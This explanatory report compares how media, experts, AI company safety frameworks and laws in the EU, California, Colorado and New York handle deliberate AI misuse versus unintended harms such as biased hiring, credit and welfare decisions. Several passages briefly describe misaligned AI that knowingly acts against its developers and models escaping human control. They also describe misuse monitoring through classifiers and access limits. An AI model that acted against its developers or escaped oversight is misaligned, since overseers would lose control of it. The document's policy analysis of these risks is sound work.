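The categories only roughly match the distinction between criminals and faulty systems. In the United States, right-wing outlets mentioned misuse most often, in 43.1% of their articles, but some of those articles accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda". The discrimination category included complaints that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, which counted the same as a story about biased mortgage software.

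The same researchers' *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of them, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, privacy in 13.6%, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, and existential risks in 7.2%. These figures support the same conclusion, but not independently, because the researchers used the same news archive and probably many of the same articles. The language model was also less accurate at sorting them.

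Neither study can determine whether misuse gets too much coverage. That would require a measure of how much harm each kind causes, and incident databases can't provide one because they rely on the same press. Both studies count articles regardless of prominence and leave out much of what newspapers publish behind paywalls. They also end about a year before Anthropic disclosed the first cyberattacks carried out largely by AI, so the balance may have changed.

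A story is easier to tell quickly when it has a culprit, and the theory of collusion over GameStop supplied one within hours. Investigations of faulty systems take longer, but reporters have done many. Allaham and colleagues credit journalists with helping to expose the Dutch benefits affair and alleged racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending.

### What experts and the public fear

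Experts do not agree on a single leading danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 areas of risk, the three they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%.

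Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so the figure for weapons and cyberattacks is high, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left that area out of their top three. Concentrated power and the loss of a shared reality are also largely diffuse harms. Over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns of all the experts but only 20th for severity, which specialists in each area rated separately. If attention to attackers had made experts overlook over-reliance, one would expect it to rank lower as a concern than for severity.

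Members of the public seem to worry more about AI's effects on ordinary life than about criminals using it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, names job losses, privacy violations and loss of control as the main concerns. In one global survey, 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. In a British survey from 2018, 29% said they would avoid AI for fear that it might replace their job. These results make it hard to argue that fear of criminals dominates public opinion, but many of the surveys are old and their questions differed. A current poll that covered AI-assisted fraud, biased decisions and job losses in one question would be much more useful.

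### Does one fear push out another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of distraction. Its three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

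Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. If catastrophe stories distract people from immediate risks, those who read them should have rated these risks lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups.

| Rating of immediate risks | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
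|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fall of 0.42 in May was very close to significant and would have supported the distraction claim, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. Catastrophe stories did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

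This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people forget present harms. But the experiments tested stories about catastrophe, and stories about bad actors could have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also grouped biased decisions with deepfake pornography and misinformation, so the "immediate risks" include deliberate harm. If a story about hackers made people worry more about deepfakes and less about biased loan decisions, their average concern about immediate risks could stay the same.

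Participants could also rate every risk highly, because a high rating for one did not limit the ratings for others. A parliament has limited time and cannot give every risk priority. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result counts against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but leaves open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

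A better experiment would give some people stories about AI-assisted fraud, others stories about a faulty welfare score, and others stories about an unrelated subject. Everyone would then divide a fixed sum between preventing the two kinds of harm, and do so again a few weeks later. To study institutions, researchers could track a regulator's staff and spending before and after a major AI-assisted cyberattack and compare the changes with those at a similar regulator elsewhere. Without studies like these, the claim that stories about bad actors draw attention away from diffuse harm is a plausible guess.

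### The critics' case

Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote one of the best-known statements of the distraction argument, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). They argue that AI already enables discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and that software for managing workers helps employers underpay them. They say AI companies, meanwhile, warn of extinction and publish poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

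Their complaint is about imagined future harm rather than bad actors. The present dangers they list include defamation and deepfake pornography, which people usually commit on purpose. They also say that language models cannot reason, which is out of date for later models. That weakens their case for calling the larger dangers imaginary, but regulators could still neglect present discrimination however capable the models become.

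*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. In it, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously too, but they object to calculations in which even a small probability of extinction, multiplied by countless future lives, outweighs any harm to people alive today. They argue that anyone who reasons this way can't treat present and future harms as comparable, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that such calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains over slower ones, such as human rights violations that erode a democracy until it can no longer handle a crisis.

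They also think this focus suits AI companies, since worrying about a future superintelligence requires little of them now. As evidence of influence, they cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and a fellow it funded in the office of an American senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. These examples show that people worried about extreme risks have money and access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to victims of biased software or that the senator neglected those victims.

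*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) states most clearly the charge that talk of bad users protects companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that his company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them to use its product responsibly. Maitra and colleagues argue that if something then goes wrong, the blame is likely to fall on the user rather than on weak safeguards. They see the same pattern in chatbots that sound confident but carry a small notice to check important information, and in companion apps that remind lonely teenagers they are not talking to a person.

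They cite research on climate policy in which talk of personal responsibility crowded out talk of collective action, because public debate has "limited attention bandwidth". This is a reason to think explanations compete for attention, but it comes from another field. Most of their examples also concern careless or vulnerable users rather than people who intend harm. When an attacker is involved, blame may stay with the company, since people can ask why its product was so easy to abuse.

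### Attention as a share and as an amount

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and rejects most of it. One of the writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they are not neutral, but their replies can be checked against the record. In their reconstruction, critics believe that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Critics then infer that such talk distracts from present harm.

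Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives in other industries have dominated policy debates without any talk of extinction. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias and job losses as well as larger dangers. They cite Grunewald, who found in 2023 that as concern about extinction rose, online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, as did funding for organisations in the field.

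They conclude that attention to one harm does not always reduce attention to others, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. The Californian example is less helpful here because laws against deepfakes mostly target people who mean harm. Biden's order is a better example, but President Trump has since rescinded it.

Steady interest in AI ethics does not show whether attention to bad actors draws effort away from other harms, either. Suppose a regulator has 40 people working on biased decisions and 10 on misuse. After a wave of cyberattacks, it hires more staff, bringing the totals to 45 and 55. The share working on bias has fallen from 80% to 45%, although their number has risen. A critic could call that distraction, while a defender could say that both areas gained staff. Deciding between them would require knowing how many people the regulator would have assigned to bias without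 the attacks.

Another reply is that algorithmic bias was a prominent subject well before chatbots made AI misuse a popular fear. Bigman and colleagues list cases that drew attention between 2016 and 2019, involving parole, health care, credit scores, job advertisements and Amazon's hiring program. A 2018 study of the British press, which Allaham and colleagues cite, found that left-leaning outlets were already emphasising discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. It is harder to say whether bias stayed as prominent afterwards, because the two large studies of news coverage begin in 2022 and have no earlier period for comparison.

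The Dutch benefits affair is a stronger example of an institution misled by its attention to bad actors, although the suspects were parents rather than users of AI. Officials looking for fraud misread the evidence of harm and took families in trouble for fraudsters who had been caught.

### When nobody is to blame

Turning attention away from bad actors also has a drawback. Bigman and colleagues note that outrage can move people to punish unfair treatment and organise against it. Their participants were less willing to hold a company liable when they saw no prejudice behind its decision. A campaigner who insists that a biased system is nobody's fault may therefore make it easier for the company to avoid paying for the damage.

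It may also be untrue, as the early legal advice against Robodebt and the reported warnings before the Minab strike suggest. A report that names the people who were warned and states what they knew can blame the right conduct without inventing malicious intent.

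## How laws and company safety policies treat each kind of risk

The safety policies of companies that build the most capable AI models mainly cover deliberate misuse and models that act against their developers' wishes. Biased hiring scores and wrongful demands to repay benefits are covered mostly by laws on particular uses of AI, and legislators in Europe and Colorado have recently delayed or narrowed those laws.

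### What the leading companies promise

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts AI risks by what a developer can do about them. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which causes harm that it "knows", in a very broad sense, its developer did not want. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs repair. Structural risks, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described them, are those that changing one person or system would not prevent.

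The paper covers only misuse and misalignment in depth. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages, already makes disastrous accidents very rare, and because defences that can stop an attacker should also stop an error. It leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create alone.

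Those reasons are fair in a paper about harm to humanity as a whole, but they don't apply to smaller harms. The Dutch tax authority's strong defences against fraudsters ruined the parents. The paper also makes an exception for armies, which may deploy unsafe systems because they are competing with an enemy.

The paper classifies biased loan decisions as a form of misalignment, on the grounds that part of a model may change its assessment based on the applicant's protected status. A developer could in principle find that fault by examining the model. But a model may also refuse more minority applicants because they have little credit history, in which case it may have no such fault.

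Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns these priorities into company policy. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. For each, it defines "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. If a model reaches one, the company must document why its safeguards are adequate before releasing it to the public. The framework mentions structural risks only as something that automated AI research might make worse, and the company leaves other harms to its general responsibility practices.

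Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under that policy, assesses risks from misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. InfoQ (2026) reported on the Chinese news site ifeng that OpenAI published a new framework on 18 November for managing safety throughout a frontier model's life.

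By late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions about jobs, credit, housing or public services without human review, and Anthropic's required a qualified person to check the output in some of the same fields. Both policies leave the review to the customer and depend on reviewers to question the system's output, which people often fail to do.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable". In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object that the leading companies' frameworks concentrate on catastrophic events and leave out slower effects such as large-scale discrimination. An early draft of their paper covered only malicious use, and they widened it after workshops with outside experts.

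They are right about the gap, but a capability threshold would be a poor way to fill it. The pymetrics hiring models could do little more than compare game results, yet they still produced adverse impact. A limit on outcomes would work better. A developer could give its model pairs of loan or job applications that differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and withhold the model if its answers within a pair differed too much.

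### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI and, separately, the most powerful general-purpose models. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Suppliers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system. Anyone harmed by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation.

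The Act's rules for models apply however customers use the models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Some of the harms in earlier cases would fall outside both sets of rules. The Act doesn't cover military systems such as Maven. It also doesn't count software as AI if the software only carries out rules that people wrote, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, which divided annual income by 26.

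The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would affect tools that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the new date for Annex III and describes a ban that the same law added.

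| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Full enforcement of those duties by the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

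Officially, lawmakers delayed the duties so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. That is reasonable, since a firm can't easily prove that its hiring tool is accurate enough if nobody has said how to measure accuracy. But rules aimed at mostly unintended harm will now start 16 months late, while the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as ComplexDiscovery noted. The new ban on sexual deepfakes needed only a few months. A ban on an obviously abusive product is simpler to write than a standard for a useful one, so the difference in timing doesn't prove that lawmakers cared less about biased decisions.

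EU data protection law already gives people some protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implied.

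### Discrimination in the code of practice

The AI Act states the duties of model developers only in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives the details.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The second draft, a month later, kept it. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies might consider. The final code, published that July, requires every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides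 whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to qualify.

The drafters had a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and discrimination does not require such capabilities. A crude scoring formula can discriminate as badly as the best chatbot. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. If thousands of employers build hiring tools on one model, the tools may all inherit the same bias, and an employer who checks only its own applicants may have too few to notice. Only the developer can test the model once for everybody. Making that test optional therefore leaves a gap, even though the high-risk rules will eventually cover the employers' tools.

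### Frontier law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with making weapons, cyberattacks by a model acting on its own, and escape from human control. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up across many separate decisions. The Dutch benefits affair, for example, has cost the state €6.9 billion in recovery work alone, but it would not meet the definition because it consisted of tens of thousands of such decisions.

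Bills in Congress have mostly dealt with the two kinds of harm separately. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. It is mostly about loss of control and weapons, although it also lists dangers to civil liberties and the labour market. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to assess the effects of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed either bill or any of the frontier AI bills that followed.

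Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The dangers he names are cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model. Such a law would tell the public much more about what AI companies build, but it would do little for someone denied a loan because of a ten-year-old scoring formula.

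### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, removes that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

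What remains is mainly a right to know and to object. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sets out the duties for decisions about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits:

- Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its known limitations are.
- Organisations that use the system must tell people so when they encounter it.
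- If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language.
- That person can correct false data and ask for meaningful human review.

These rights would have helped the Dutch parents. They are less useful against bias that shows up only across many applicants, because a rejected applicant who receives an honest explanation still can't see how the tool treated everyone else. The act creates no new right to sue, but it settles how courts should divide fault between developers and their customers in lawsuits under existing discrimination law, which is the central question in *Mobley v. Workday*.

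Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed. This gives companies little financial reason to look for problems before someone complains. The law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though a pending challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

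### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a law of this kind. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool have needed an independent bias audit of the tool from within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability, and employers may keep using a tool with a ratio far below 0.8.

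The city's rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers. Pooling can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

Few employers seem to have published anything. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer's tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

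The state comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. Complaints are a poor way to find violations here because rejected applicants usually don't know that a tool was involved, and they may not have received the notice that should have told them.

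### Stopping people who mean harm

Developers mostly try to prevent misuse by limiting access and monitoring users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes several layers of defense: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations with classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, restricting risky abilities to approved users, and guarding the model against theft.

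The best controlled evidence that such safeguards work is Amazon's repeat trial, in which changes to a model and its filters reduced its help with radiological attack plans to below the company's threshold. Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked several accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. Monitoring therefore catches some suspicious users, but nobody can count the ones it misses, and a blocked user can try another company or an open-weight model.

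Monitoring also has the same false-alarm problem as welfare scoring. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning an attack, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest people, many of them probably biologists or security engineers. If the company bans everyone it flags and never answers appeals, its effort to stop attackers will harm innocent people, as the Dutch tax authority did, though losing an account is much less serious than losing a home.

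The benefits of restricting access fade with time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models and policies aimed at a given level of ability. The best model costs more to build each year, so a rule about the frontier affects only a few companies. But once one company has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. If matching a dangerous model costs $100 million today and the cost falls by two-thirds a year, it will be about $1.2 million in four years. Toner concludes that limiting access is the wrong main strategy for anything longer than a couple of years. It is still useful for the first two years if someone uses that time to prepare hospitals, DNA suppliers and software makers for when everyone has the capability.

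### Finding harm that nobody meant

The user of a benefits formula is the government, so blocking the user does not fix a faulty formula. The usual remedies are impact assessments, notice, appeals and access to data for outsiders, but the evidence for them is uneven.

An impact assessment can work if the people carrying it out can stop the project. Amsterdam tested its welfare model, found bias and dropped it. Australian government lawyers warned about Robodebt's legality before it began, but the scheme went ahead. New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish results does little if employers can decide it doesn't apply to them. Colorado's 30-day explanations are still untested because nobody has yet had to provide one.

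Appeals have corrected thousands of individual decisions, including some 3,600 in the English-test affair. But they come too late for people who have already left the country, and they rarely help if the rule is wrong and the judges accept it, as the highest Dutch administrative court did until 2019. Officials can also learn about their system from every successful appeal, but the Home Office studied only a fraction of the cases it lost.

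Data access has the strongest record of revealing harm. Researchers found the gaps in pymetrics' recommendations because the company shared its records, and journalists could compare Amsterdam's model with its caseworkers because the city answered their requests. Access can also produce evidence in a system's favour, as it did when New York's financial regulator examined the Apple Card. Pymetrics and Amsterdam cooperated voluntarily, but an organisation with something to hide is unlikely to do so. That is a good reason to make access compulsory, while protecting the privacy of the people in the files.

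*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, helps explain why evidence matters so much here by comparing self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone knows which company made it, and the safest firms have done best in the market. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so companies have had less reason to change. Hiring and credit scoring are like social media in this respect.

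### One set of rules or two?

There are good reasons to regulate deliberate and unintended harm separately. The remedies can conflict, since publishing how a misuse filter works helps attackers evade it, while keeping a hiring tool secret mostly protects it from scrutiny. The power to prevent misuse also lies with a few developers, whereas the power to prevent unintended harm lies with thousands of employers, banks and public offices. Labour inspectors, financial regulators and courts already understand those fields, and discrimination law applied to them long before anyone used machine learning, so a new AI agency would have to learn what existing institutions already know.

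This case depends on the sector laws being adequate and enforced. In the United States, the federal government has stopped treating unintentional discrimination as unlawful in most lending outside housing. New York's department had a suitable law but hardly enforced it. Dividing the subject into separate areas can also leave nobody responsible for biased decisions if the developer leaves them to employers, an employer leaves them to its supplier, and the supplier blames the customer's settings.

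Separate rules also handle cases that involve both kinds of risk badly. A classifier meant to prevent misuse can wrongly ban honest scientists, who then need notice and an appeal. A general-purpose model that screens job applicants falls under both of the EU's tracks, but the code of practice lets the developer decide that discrimination isn't its concern. Two sets of rules would work if each regulator had to share evidence about the other's problem, and if neither set took effect years before the other.

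### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that limit damage whatever its cause. They think AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that people can still control. In their view, the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, because harm depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

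They also reverse the usual ranking of risks. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, catastrophic dangers matter far less than entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and concentrated power, because these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they don't expect such harms to threaten humanity's existence.

The paper's proposed policies fall into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds up knowledge and expertise, for instance in government, and the third includes early warnings, incident reporting and protection for whistle-blowers. According to the paper, these three groups would help however AI develops. It acknowledges that the fourth, which includes releasing open models and spreading power among several regulators, could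 backfire if AI became hard to control. Its most distinctive proposals therefore depend on its forecast of how AI will develop.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should adapt to AI's effects as well as restrict what models can do, and it applied this argument to both intentional misuse and unintended consequences.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions on access could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They suggested that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together, whereas a president acting alone can give orders to a handful of AI companies. They added that restricting the companies is also more satisfying because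 it puts the burden on those who create the risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the argument in November with less reliance on slow progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and treat model alignment as only one of several others. The article announces their new research organisation, which gives them an interest in describing resilience as neglected, but others have reached similar conclusions. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, judges a country's success with AI by the benefits that remain after losses from accidents, misuse and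 wider disruption. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American power, water and other essential services are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them from its risks. Even *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, says their policies may be right for other reasons.

The historical evidence for resilience is encouraging but limited. After the first computer worms, software makers learned to repair flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments didn't respond by restricting computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down large websites. People would have much less time to learn how to respond to a contagious virus, so the evidence is weaker for biology than for cybersecurity.

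Different victims also need different kinds of resilience. A hospital that can work on paper for a week will cope with a cyberattack or a faulty software update, even if it doesn't know which one it is facing. Backups don't help a job applicant whom every employer's software wrongly rejects. The applicant needs someone to find the error and reverse the decision, which requires a legal right and an official with the time to enforce it.
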